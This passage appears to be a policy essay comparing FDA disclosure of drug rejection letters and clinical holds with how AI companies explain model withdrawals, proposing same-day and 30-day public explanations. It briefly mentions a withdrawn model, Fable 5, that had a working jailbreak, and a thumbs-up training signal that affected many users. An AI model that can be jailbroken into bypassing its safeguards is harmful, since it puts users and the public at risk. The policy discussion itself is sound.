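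Fear of lawsuits can make companies either more or less open about their reasons. The law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors may use differences between a company's statement and the FDA's letter as evidence in court. When nobody else publishes the facts, as with most AI withdrawals, saying little is often legally safer, because an admission that managers overrode their testers could help someone suing over the harm. Legislators could bar the use of prompt safety reports as proof of fault, though plaintiffs should still be able to obtain the underlying records.

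Security is the best reason for withholding details about a model like Fable 5, but it justifies withholding only the jailbreak technique. Instructions for a working jailbreak would help attackers until the company fixed the weakness, and perhaps afterward if other models shared it.

When the reasons for a decision stay secret, developers repeat one another's mistakes. The FDA says this happens with rejected drugs, although it has not published a count. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes an expert who calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge." There may be even more to learn from clinical holds, because Peter Marks blamed many gene therapy holds on inexperienced sponsors, who can't study the letters that earlier applicants received. An AI company can repeat a mistake on a much larger scale, since a training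 method like OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may affect hundreds of millions of users within a day or two.

Regulators and AI companies could explain a stop to the public in two steps. On the day of the stop, they would name the product and the type of danger, and tell users what to do. Within 30 days, the FDA's deadline for explaining a hold to a sponsor, they would add the cause, the timeline and the tests that failed, withholding only manufacturing secrets or methods of attack. OpenAI did most of this for GPT-4o within a week. For Fable 5, the government could have disclosed which agency evaluated the model, when it finished and the conditions for lifting the order, and none of that would have helped an attacker.
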